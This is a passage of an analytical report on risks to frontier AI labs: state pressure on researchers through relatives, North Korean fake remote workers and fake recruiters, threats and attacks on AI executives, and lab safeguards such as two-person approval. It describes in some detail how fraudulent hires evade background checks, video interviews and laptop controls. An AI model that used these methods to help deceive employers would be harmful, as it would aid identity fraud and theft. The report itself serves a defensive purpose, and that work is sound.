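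Lawyers dispute that reading. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued, in a declaration that Huawei submitted to an American regulator, that Chinese law doesn't let the authorities force companies to plant spying tools in their equipment. The firm relied partly on Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an expert on Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that formal limits matter little if nobody can enforce them against the security services in court. Jeremy Daum, of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, thinks foreign readers exaggerate what Article 7 requires, but also that the Chinese state can put pressure on people with or without it.

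If Clarke and Daum are right about enforcement, a researcher's exposure depends more on where their family lives than on their passport. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a researcher who has become an American has no duty under Article 7, but may still be pressured through parents in Wuhan. A Chinese citizen whose close relatives have all moved to California does have the legal duty, but is much harder to threaten.

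States can apply pressure through exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country. Chinese law allows them against foreigners as well as citizens, for example during criminal investigations or business disputes. The American academics Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 cases involving foreigners between 1995 and 2019. Victor and Cynthia Liu, American siblings, went to China in 2018 to visit family and couldn't leave until 2021, while the authorities sought their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud. In 2025 China stopped an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving after he went there to see relatives.

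Courts and journalists have also documented threats that reached people living abroad. In June 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father from China to persuade him, and a note left at his house said his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. Dissidents and journalists face similar pressure. In 2018, after Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur American journalist, reported on mass detention in Xinjiang, the authorities there detained about two dozen of her relatives.

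These cases prove that Chinese officials sometimes use families as leverage, but not how often they do so to obtain technology. The targets were fugitives, critics or their relatives, and the state wanted to bring them home or silence them. Getting a researcher to hand over secrets for years is different, because the researcher has to keep cooperating and could go to the FBI at any time.

A case closer to espionage involves two men whom American authorities arrested over the recruitment of US Navy personnel. After their arrest, they said they had not been free to refuse the MSS, according to The Korea Daily. The claim may be true, but defendants also have an obvious reason to make it.

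The public evidence is much weaker for AI researchers. No court has found that a state threatened the family of a frontier lab employee to obtain model weights or algorithmic insights. In May 2025 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reported that Chinese intelligence was gathering information on the university's research, including work on AI, and that some Chinese students were under pressure to help. The report relied heavily on anonymous interviews, which outsiders can't check, though people who fear for their parents have good reason to stay anonymous.

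States can put pressure on families through ordinary scholarship contracts. Students on China Scholarship Council grants generally have to return to China for two years after their studies and name guarantors, often relatives, who must repay the money if the student breaks the terms. Many governments attach conditions to scholarships, and the threat of debt is far less frightening than the threat of detention, but it could still matter to a doctoral student who has an offer from an American lab and whose parents can't afford the repayment.

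### China restricts its own researchers

Chinese officials seem to worry that other countries could do the same to their experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip, as they believed it had done with Huawei's finance chief in Canada in 2018.

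That March, The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. Neither report shows that a foreign intelligence service had approached anyone. The restrictions may also have been meant to make it harder for foreign companies to hire the researchers.

Even so, the reported rules treat a small group of people as a national asset that another state could question, recruit or detain, much as Aschenbrenner treated the staff of American labs. American companies can't copy China's remedy, because they have no right to keep an employee's passport. The remedy also means that researchers who stay at home miss conferences and informal conversations where they could learn about other people's work.

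### Finding the targets and warning them

Clustering makes targets easier to find. Suppose 600 people know a valuable training method. If they all work among the 20,900 researchers and engineers whom Zeki counted at ten AI companies, about one in 35 of those employees is worth approaching, compared with about one in 1,250 if the 600 were scattered among the 751,000 tech workers with AI skills in CBRE's count. Professional profiles and the author lists of papers narrow the search further, so an intelligence service that used to need a talent spotter like Ji could do much of that work remotely.

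But a spy who approaches several people at the same company also risks exposure. Suppose each person has a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing to help and a 1 in 10 chance of telling the security team, and the spy approaches them one at a time. About 95% of the time, someone will report the spy before anyone agrees to help, and the company can warn everyone else. If only 1 person in 100 reports the approach, that figure falls to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a lab gains from employees who are willing to report approaches. If the same people worked at 50 small companies that didn't share information, each company might see one odd message and ignore it.

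Governments also have fewer companies to contact, but the Huang case shows that a government may still not warn even one of the best-known people in the industry. A large lab can help its staff on its own, such as by lending them empty laptops for trips abroad, paying for a lawyer, or naming someone to call after a strange request. But it can't protect an employee's father in Chengdu, even when researchers are concentrated in fewer companies.

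People under that kind of pressure will report it only if they trust how the report will be handled. The Straits Times notes that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. An employee whose right to stay in the country depends on their job may reasonably fear that reporting a threat will make them look like a security risk. Screening staff by origin would give them another reason to keep quiet.

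## How do North Korean workers and fake recruiters get in?

North Korea runs two operations against technology companies, and news coverage often confuses them. In one, it gets its own people hired as remote workers, so it doesn't have to win over a company's researchers. These workers use borrowed or invented identities and have help from people in the target country who host their computers. In the other, hackers pose as recruiters and persuade job-seekers to run harmful software. No frontier lab is publicly known to have hired one of these workers or to have lost secrets to a fake recruiter. In the closest case, which was indirect, OpenAI downloaded a harmful update to a free software tool in March 2026 after hackers, whom Google linked to North Korea, tricked the tool's maintainer.

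### Working from someone else's house

The worker, who often lives in North Korea, China or Russia, applies for a remote job as somebody else. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, a worker who gets an offer asks the company to send the laptop to an American address, often blaming a last-minute move or a family emergency. A paid helper at that address keeps the laptop switched on and connected, and the worker operates it from abroad. To the company, it looks like a laptop on an ordinary home internet connection. Investigators call a home that hosts such machines a laptop farm.

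Often the employer pays the wages into the bank account of another person, who keeps a fee and forwards the rest. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries described this arrangement in their joint *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). RTHK (2026) reported that North Korea dismissed the warning as a political accusation.

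Helpers used to do little more than host laptops. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), workers now also pay Americans to attend interviews, appear on camera, lend their professional networking accounts, and even give fingerprints or urine samples. Some workers hand the whole job to a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. One person may therefore pass the interview, another do the work and a third collect the pay.

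McKenzie (2026), an independent researcher, described this division of labour in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* after talking their way into a North Korean team's online workspace. The team had recruited one woman for her spoken English, although she had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. Within days, it had her meet a client's chief executive, while colleagues already working for the same client did the technical work. McKenzie alleges that an American staffing firm that offers AI and software engineers to start-ups was a front for the team, but no court has tested this allegation.

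### What the workers earn

The US Treasury says these schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85% to 90% of what the workers earn.

American prosecutors have mostly caught the helpers, who live where U.S. authorities can arrest them. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said her operation had used 68 stolen identities, reached more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. In October 2026 prosecutors charged 14 people in another case (Otto 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The prosecutors allege that two Americans helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026.

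These totals average roughly $55,000 per company in Chapman's case and $43,000 in the newer one. Both are less than a year's pay for most American software engineers, so many of the jobs probably ended within months or were part-time.

Raids have seized many laptops without ending the scheme. The FBI reported in July 2025 that it had searched 21 premises and taken 137 laptops, an average of six or seven at each. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices, an average of fewer than five at each. Two operations are too few to show a trend, but the drop fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose fewer in any one raid.

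A Virginia man with a top secret clearance pleaded guilty in October to helping North Korean workers get remote jobs, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). He is due to be sentenced on January 28. The scheme has also spread beyond the United States. Also in October, South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case at a South Korean company, according to Park's *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026).

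### Wages, theft and extortion

Most of these workers seem to want a salary. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes Treasury allegations that their managers set earnings targets and monitor whether the workers meet them. A worker with a target has good reason to do the job adequately and avoid attention, and stealing files would put the next pay cheque at risk.

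Even a worker who wants only the wages takes the employer's information. The FBI says that the workers almost always remove data, because most of them have to record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working. They record on their own computers, sometimes several connections away from the company's laptop. Limits on file transfers wouldn't stop this, because no file leaves the laptop. For a frontier lab, this would be a serious leak of algorithmic insight. A worker who spent a month fixing bugs in training code would produce a month of video of that code, even if no one in Pyongyang had asked for it.

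Companies often learn of deliberate theft when the job ends. WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) quotes an FBI warning that workers, once discovered, hold stolen code hostage until the company pays. They often copy the code to their own accounts beforehand, and some have published it. The FBI now also reports threats of violence, including visits by paid helpers to companies that had removed the workers' accounts. An employer that suspects a worker is therefore safer if it cuts off access before confronting them.

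North Korea probably lacks the chips to use a stolen training method itself, but it could sell the method or threaten to publish it unless the lab pays a ransom. The lab might pay a lot, because publication would give the method to all its rivals at once.

### How AI helps the applicants

AI companies can see part of this fraud because the workers use their products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used its Claude models to get and keep jobs at technology companies. Anthropic's investigators thought the operatives could not perform basic technical tasks or write a professional message without AI. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, and general programming another 26%. Little of that resembles training a frontier model, but it would be enough for a job on a lab's website or internal tools.

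OpenAI's evidence about who the users were is weaker. In *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose behaviour matched other companies' reports about North Korean workers. A few months later, it banned more accounts that had produced material for possibly fraudulent applications for software and other remote jobs (OpenAI, 2025). In both cases, it said it couldn't determine the users' nationality.

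AI also lets one person hold more jobs. The law firm Skadden's guide for employers, *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), explains that workers use coding assistants to write mediocre code for several employers at once, and that this code is good enough to avoid complaints about their performance. Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026) reports that investigators from the security firm Nisos got inside one team that used a laptop farm in the United States and AI in its interviews.

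Anthropic's figures date from 2025, and models have become much better at programming since then. Employers can now learn little from a take-home test about who wrote the answers. Dependence on AI is also a poor warning sign, because honest engineers use it all day. AI companies may also see less of the problem, because a worker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any of them.

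### The recruiter who isn't hiring

Fake recruiters pose as employers instead of job applicants. A hacker contacts an engineer about an attractive job and, after some friendly messages, asks them to complete a coding test that contains harmful software. If the engineer runs the test on a computer they also use for work, the hacker may get the same access as the engineer.

The FBI described one such case in December 2024. A North Korean hacker, posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn, sent a supposed pre-employment test to an employee of Ginco, a Japanese company that makes software for managing cryptocurrency. About two months later, the hackers used the employee's access to alter a transaction by the exchange DMM, a Ginco customer, and stole $308 million without the recruiter having to talk to anyone at DMM.

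ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* (2026) reports that fake workers and fake recruiters were behind about half of the documented "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at American technology companies. In these intrusions, a person works inside the victim's network instead of leaving everything to automated software. The figure comes from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. It doesn't separate workers from recruiters, and it isn't specific to AI labs.

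The hackers also lure people with fake video calls instead of fake jobs. They take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a call on a counterfeit site, where they play secretly recorded webcam footage of earlier victims. They then claim a technical fault and offer a "fix" that installs harmful software. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) puts the thefts at more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The hackers have also targeted people who maintain widely used free software, because one infected update can reach millions of computers.

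### Has either operation reached a frontier lab?

The attackers who reached OpenAI targeted Jason Saayman, a maintainer of Axios, a free code library unrelated to the news site. According to The Hacker News (2026), they did not offer him a job but posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, and then arranged a video call that displayed a fake error message. They then used a developer's hijacked account to publish two infected versions of the library.

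On March 31, 2026, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a compromised version of the Axios developer tool. The process had access to the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac apps are genuine. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI said the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but it replaced the certificate as a precaution. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or intellectual property. OpenAI blamed its own settings, which let the process accept a new version of outside code without a waiting period. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, reported that Google had linked the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI's account doesn't mention that link.

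The closest known case to a false hire at a frontier AI lab happened at a defence company. In June 2025 American prosecutors charged a group whose helpers had set up shell companies and received at least $696,000, according to HR Dive. The Justice Department said that one victim was a Californian contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and that an overseas worker had opened files covered by arms-export controls. It didn't name the contractor, and nothing suggests the company trains frontier models.

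Jason Rebholz, chief executive of an AI security start-up, has researched deepfakes for years but was nearly fooled by an applicant for a security research job, according to ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026). The applicant had a false LinkedIn profile and an AI-generated résumé. The applicant's link to North Korea is only suspected.

There could easily be other cases at AI companies. Prosecutors usually identify victims only by industry, and a lab that discovered a false employee would have little reason to announce it. The Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms* repeats a claim that nearly every Fortune 500 company has unknowingly hired at least one North Korean worker. If that is roughly right, Alphabet and Meta, two Fortune 500 companies that own leading AI labs, have probably employed such workers, though perhaps nowhere near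 their AI research.

### Why remote start-ups are more exposed

A frontier lab that expects its researchers in the office most days is a poor target for this scheme. Many of those researchers also come from rival labs, where some of the lab's current staff have worked with them. A North Korean worker would have to invent a research career that was convincing even though nobody in a small field remembered them, and find someone who could come to the office and pass as that researcher.

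A start-up that hires remotely may know an applicant only through a screen. Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting faked voices and video, found that roughly 100 of the 827 applicants for one developer job had used false identities, according to Fortune (2025). Another founder told the magazine that about 95% of the résumés he received came from North Koreans pretending to be American. The 95% figure is one person's impression, and Pindrop has a product to sell, but both companies clearly had to sort through many false applicants.

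An employer's risk of hiring a fake candidate depends heavily on where its candidates come from. Suppose that one in eight of a start-up's remote candidates is fake, and that its checks stop 90% of the fakes without rejecting anyone genuine. About 1.4% of its hires will then be fake, and there is a 25% chance of at least one among its first 20 employees. A lab that mostly hires people its staff already know might see one fake candidate in a thousand, to use an invented figure. With the same checks, it would have only a 10% chance of at least one fake among 1,000 hires.

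Labs also depend on workers they didn't hire themselves. The FBI (2025) called contract IT work a common way in for North Korean workers. A lab may interview its own researchers repeatedly in person but give a contractor's employee a login based on the contractor's assurance. In separate guidance on extortion, the FBI (2025) advised companies to regularly audit their staffing firms' hiring practices.

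Screening only engineers isn't enough. The security firm Huntress investigated five suspected North Korean workers in 2026 who held jobs in IT, sales and marketing, and medicine, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026). A salesperson at an AI company may have no access to its models but could still read its internal messages.

### How each check fails

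A background check shows whether the person named on an application has a criminal record, but not whether the applicant is that person. In 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker who had used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. The worker had passed a background check, reference checks and four video interviews, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber firm KnowBe4 hired a fake IT worker from North Korea*.

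Documents are better evidence if somebody examines them closely. In one of the Huntress cases, two employees of the same company submitted photographs of Chinese identity cards as their own. Both photographs showed the same damage on the back because they were of the same card. Someone who compared the two files would probably have noticed, but companies usually check new staff one at a time. The FBI recommends asking for a passport, several forms of identification or a live check, but claims only that these make fraud harder.

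Video interviews fail to confirm who a candidate is when a stand-in attends or software alters the face on the screen. In several cases, managers realised only weeks later that the new employee looked or behaved differently from the person they had interviewed. A company could catch some substitutions by saving a picture from the interview, with the candidate's consent, and comparing it with the person who appears on the first day.

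A single in-person meeting makes the fraud harder, because the team has to find a convincing stand-in. But the 11 governments warned that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins even for face-to-face contact. Regular attendance is much harder to fake. A stand-in who came to the office every day would have to do the job in front of colleagues, so the team would need a real AI researcher willing to work for it.

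After hiring someone, a company can make them collect their laptop in person, refuse late changes of address, and block software that lets someone operate a computer remotely. But the workers can get around that block by connecting a small device that controls the laptop from outside. Huntress found traces of such devices in the laptops' records of what had been plugged in. Companies can look for the same traces, though some IT departments use similar devices legitimately.

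Working hours are another clue, but an ambiguous one. Three accounts in a Huntress case were most active at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time. That is also 9 a.m. in Seoul and Tokyo, and many engineers work odd hours.

Each check can be evaded, so the FBI recommends "identity in depth", or combining many weak signals throughout a person's employment. Its agents want IT, personnel and security staff to share what they know, because one department may notice a changed bank account and another a strange login. They also warn of an unusually high risk of false alarms. The workers have claimed to be American, Chinese and Eastern European, so filtering by name or accent would miss many of them and reject honest applicants. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises employers to rely on objective, job-related signs rather than assumptions about national origin or citizenship.

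None of this protects an employee who is looking for another job. People usually hide a job search from their employer, so they are unlikely to ask its security team whether an offer looks genuine. A lab can still tell its staff never to run a stranger's code on a work computer and to confirm a recruiter's identity with the company the recruiter claims to represent.

### What this means for concentration

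Concentrating researchers in a few labs probably reduces the danger from fake workers, as long as those labs keep hiring people they know and bringing them to an office. A North Korean team would have far more chances to get someone hired at 30 remote start-ups. But a merged company that filled thousands of jobs remotely would lose much of this advantage. Suppliers also remain an easier way in than getting hired.

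Fake recruiters, like intelligence services, can find their targets more easily when researchers are concentrated. People at the leading labs also get so many real offers that an extravagant false one may seem normal. The hijacked-account trick could spread quickly among AI researchers. Hiring through acquaintances keeps strangers out, but it doesn't protect against messages from a former colleague's hijacked account, because the target already trusts that colleague.

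A few labs could warn each other about fake applicants more easily than many could. North Korean teams pay freelancers to apply for as many jobs as possible, so a fake applicant rejected by one lab may soon apply to another. Three security teams could compare forged documents and delivery addresses in a short weekly call. They would need to be careful with names, because the name on a fake application often belongs to a victim of identity theft, who may later apply for a job themselves.

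## Are AI researchers and executives in physical danger?

Some AI executives are in physical danger. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other people have threatened staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents seem to have come from hostility to AI, mental illness or bad jokes. There is no publicly known case of anyone using or threatening violence to get secrets out of an AI researcher. Angry strangers usually target famous people, whereas someone who wanted a lab's secrets would target an employee with access to them, who may be unknown outside the company. Protecting famous executives therefore does little to protect these employees.

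### The attack on Sam Altman's home

FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges in a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a lit incendiary device that set fire to a gate at Altman's home before dawn on April 10. About 80 minutes later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found him carrying more incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt. The complaint doesn't name the victims, but Altman and OpenAI both confirmed that they were the targets (Fortune, 2026).

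Moreno-Gama was also carrying a document, apparently his own work, about "our impending extinction" from AI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he used it to call for killing AI companies' chief executives and their investors, and listed names and supposed addresses. The U.S. attorney said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Nothing in the allegations suggests that he wanted model weights or research.

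He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. In state court, he pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday. In July, a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19, and his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

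An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The defence lawyer instead described it as a vandalism case that prosecutors had inflated to win a billionaire's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Someone with psychosis can still plan a journey, so evidence of planning doesn't settle what the attacker's mental state was.

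Police have also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). That call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

### Threats against offices and staff

In November 2025, before the firebombing, Wired reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of an alleged threat from a man previously associated with an activist group. The group said it was committed to non-violence, and no attack followed.

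Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby and showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to records described in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). The incident ended without violence or an arrest. Taken literally, he was warning about somebody else's plan, but the guard had little way of knowing whether to believe that.

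The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to mutilate employees' children as "punishment" for what he claimed was a theft. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Ordinary staff therefore face threats too, although the only serious known attack was on a chief executive.

Some people threaten AI companies through the companies' own products. In a consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive in a conversation with Claude. Brinsa writes that Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations to police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026)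 reports that police raided the man's home after he told Claude in November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke made out of frustration with the chatbot's answers.

There is no public count of threats against AI companies, so the trend is hard to measure. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reported in July that such threats were increasing. The available survey covers the whole technology industry. In it, 66% of American security chiefs at technology companies had seen a significant rise in threats of violence against executives over two years, compared with 42% of security chiefs across all industries, according to The Next Web's *Why rising threats against tech executives may signal a deeper crisis* (2026). Allied Universal, which commissioned the survey, sells security services, and the answers date from 2025, before the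 attack on Altman's home.

Companies could monitor their critics, but criticism is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, also reports that 52% of Americans now worry about AI. That is more than 100 million adults, nearly all of whom will never threaten anyone. Investigators are much more likely to find dangerous people if they start with specific threats, as police did in most of these cases.

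### Would kidnappers want an AI researcher?

The known attempts to get secrets from AI labs have been quieter. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, allegedly used a hidden recorder (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). States have pressured people through relatives abroad, but no public case shows a state doing this to get a frontier lab's secrets from a researcher. The lack of known kidnappings is stronger evidence that none have happened than the lack of known thefts is for thefts, because colleagues and family would soon notice a missing researcher, though a threat made in private could easily stay secret.

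Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders show what can happen when one person's knowledge unlocks something valuable. In May 2025, New York prosecutors accused two men of holding an Italian man captive for weeks and torturing him to get the password to his Bitcoin. Both pleaded not guilty. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency security company Ledger, and his partner. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another co-founder before police freed the couple.

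Coercion works in such cases because one frightened person can hand over the asset, and the owner usually can't reverse the transfer. The kidnapper can see immediately whether the money has arrived and can spend it without special equipment. There may also be no one else who could notice the transfer and stop it.

A lab's secrets are much less convenient for criminals. Copying a large weights file from a guarded server takes time, and the lab can shut off an employee's access as soon as it suspects something. A thief who gets the weights still needs expensive chips to run them, or a buyer who has those chips. A training method is even harder to extract by force, because a kidnapper who isn't an expert can't tell whether a researcher's explanation is complete or true. Criminals therefore have little reason to kidnap researchers for secrets when there are easier ways to make money.

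Criminals might kidnap a researcher for ransom. Some researchers hold shares worth millions of dollars, and criminals can identify them from news reports about their pay. This risk is similar to the one cryptocurrency holders face. Because it comes from the researcher's or employer's wealth, better protection of model weights would not reduce it.

A foreign intelligence service would have less trouble with the technology, since its own experts could check the victim's answers. But a violent kidnapping would alert the lab and the FBI, and the victim could no longer supply new information. A recruited employee or a hidden microphone can produce secrets for months. A state would probably use violence only if it needed something urgently and quieter methods had failed.

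### Requiring a second person

Labs can make coercion less useful by requiring two people to approve any action that would release a valuable secret, such as a copy of the model weights. A kidnapper who controls one approver then has to control the other too, or get that person to approve the request without coercion.

Suppose a criminal group could sell a stolen model for $50 million and has a 30% chance of forcing the right employee to copy it undetected. The attempt is worth $15 million on average. If the risk of prison and other costs are equivalent to $5 million, the group expects to gain $10 million. If the group has to coerce two people, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of succeeding with both is 9%. The attempt is then worth $4.5 million on average and the costs double to $10 million, so the group expects to lose $5.5 million.

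These numbers are invented, and the result depends on what the model is worth to the attacker. A state that valued the model at $1 billion would still expect to gain $80 million from coercing both people, compared with $295 million if it needed to coerce only one. Two-person approval could deter most criminals but still leave a determined government with a reason to try.

The rule also fails if the second person approves requests without checking them. If kidnappers coerce only one employee, an alert colleague who stops 80% of suspicious requests reduces the kidnappers' chance of success from 30% to 6%. A colleague who stops only 10% reduces it to 27%. The approver needs enough time and information to ask why a copy is necessary. A waiting period before large transfers would also give others a chance to notice a problem.

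The two people should also be hard to coerce together. If they share a house, as some AI researchers in San Francisco do, one kidnapping could capture both, and the attackers' chance of success would rise from 9% back towards 30%. A single administrator should not be able to switch the rule off either, because attackers would then need to coerce only that person.

Two-person approval protects employees only if potential attackers know about it. Kidnappers may not believe a researcher who truthfully says that they can't release the weights alone. A lab can say publicly that no single employee can export its models while keeping secret who the approvers are and how the system works.

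Requiring a second person's approval is a much weaker defence for algorithmic insights, because software can't enforce that requirement when someone speaks. Compartmentalization limits what one captive could reveal, unless the whole secret is short.

### Killing scientists to slow a programme

A state might also attack researchers to slow a rival's programme, which doesn't require their cooperation. Attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli officials considered the head of Iran's earlier nuclear weapons work, was killed in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel for these killings, but Israel did not officially claim responsibility. During the war of June 2025, Israel openly targeted Iranian nuclear scientists and said it had killed more than a dozen.

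The killings before 2025 may not have achieved much. In April 2021, five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than it had ever gone. But enrichment is only one part of making a bomb, and Fakhrizadeh's main expertise was in another part. Nobody can know how far the programme would have got if he and the others had lived.

Killing a few researchers would probably delay AI even less. Frontier methods are spread among several competing companies, staff often move between those companies, and rivals can rediscover many of the methods. A government that killed American researchers in California would also risk war with the United States, whereas Israel and Iran had already been in a covert conflict for years. The comparison with Israel and Iran would be more relevant if a war had already begun and one side thought AI was about to decide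 it.

Concentration could make such an attack more effective. If only a dozen people understood a critical system and all of them worked in one building, an attacker could set the project back by killing very few people. Two-person approval would not help, and could make matters worse if too few people were left to approve the lab's work. The best defence is to have several people in different places who can replace each other, but sharing secrets with more people raises the risk of a leak.

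Moreno-Gama described AI as a threat to human survival, so his alleged motive is closer to that of a state trying to slow a programme than a spy trying to steal from it. He didn't have a state's resources, and the people on his list were executives and investors, whom companies can replace.

### Who gets protection

Publicly traded companies must disclose spending on security that counts as a personal benefit for their top executives. Meta spends about $27 million a year protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family, according to The Daily Beast. Nvidia raised its spending on Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, from $2.2 million to $3.5 million in 2024, citing his growing fame and his lobbying over exports to China. Amazon's spending on its chief executive, Andy Jassy, rose from $986,000 to $1.1 million in a year, and it spends another $1.6 million on its founder, Jeff Bezos.

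These figures don't measure the danger from opponents of AI. Meta's figure mostly reflects Zuckerberg's long-standing fame, and companies outside AI have also increased protection. Fortune (2025) reported that the restaurant chain Chipotle gave its chief executive personal security as a precaution after the "highly publicized murder" of another company's executive. The software company Strategy, known for its Bitcoin holdings, raised its annual limit on security spending for its chairman from $1.4 million to $2 million.

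OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are spending millions of dollars on their executives' safety, according to Il Post. Much less is public about protection for researchers. Office guards protect everyone inside, as they did when Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters, but they don't protect employees at home. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025), common measures include monitoring online threats, which can help any employee, and risk assessments for company leaders, especially when they travel.

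Full personal protection for every researcher would be impractical. At $1.1 million per person, the same as for Jassy, protecting the 20,900 researchers and engineers Zeki counted at ten AI companies would cost about $23 billion a year. A large lab could afford the $66 million to protect 60 people with access to its most valuable secrets, but many of them would probably hate living with bodyguards. A bodyguard can also draw attention to someone whose best protection was that nobody outside the lab knew what they worked on. For most researchers, it makes more sense to provide someone to call about threats, help removing their home addresses from public websites, and temporary protection when there is a specific danger.

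### Famous targets and large employers

Concentration makes the most visible targets easier to find. A few chief executives have become the public faces of AI, and their companies have well-known offices in the same region. Moreno-Gama allegedly travelled from Texas and reached both Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters in one morning. If three labs merged into one, there would be fewer famous executives to protect, but people angry about AI might direct more threats at those who remained.

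Clustering has a less clear effect on the physical danger to researchers who know secrets. They stand out less among many colleagues, and a large organization has enough staff to require two people to approve sensitive actions without stopping work. But clustering also makes these researchers easier for both kidnappers and foreign recruiters to find.

Large employers can also spread the cost of a team that assesses threats and deals with the police, as they can with network security. When several labs are in one city, the local police can notice when someone threatens more than one of them. Police elsewhere may never have heard of a small AI company, which may then have to explain why anyone would want to attack its staff.

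Founders of spinout labs may be especially exposed at first, because a well-known researcher who leaves to start a company keeps the fame but loses the old employer's guards and threat analysts. Until the new company hires its own security staff, the same person may be its public face and have sole control of its most valuable files.

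## What have the major labs done to protect their research?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published promises to protect their most capable models. Since 2025, reporters have also described new limits on which rooms employees may enter, which code they may read and which projects they may discuss. Outsiders have checked very little of this, and the news reports usually rely on unnamed employees or company statements. The promises and reports may be accurate, but independent tests would be better evidence.

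### Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic began applying the third tier of security in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to what its models can do. It described more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the model weights, and staff computers could run only software on an approved list. Anthropic had also begun to cap the rate at which data could leave the systems that held the weights.

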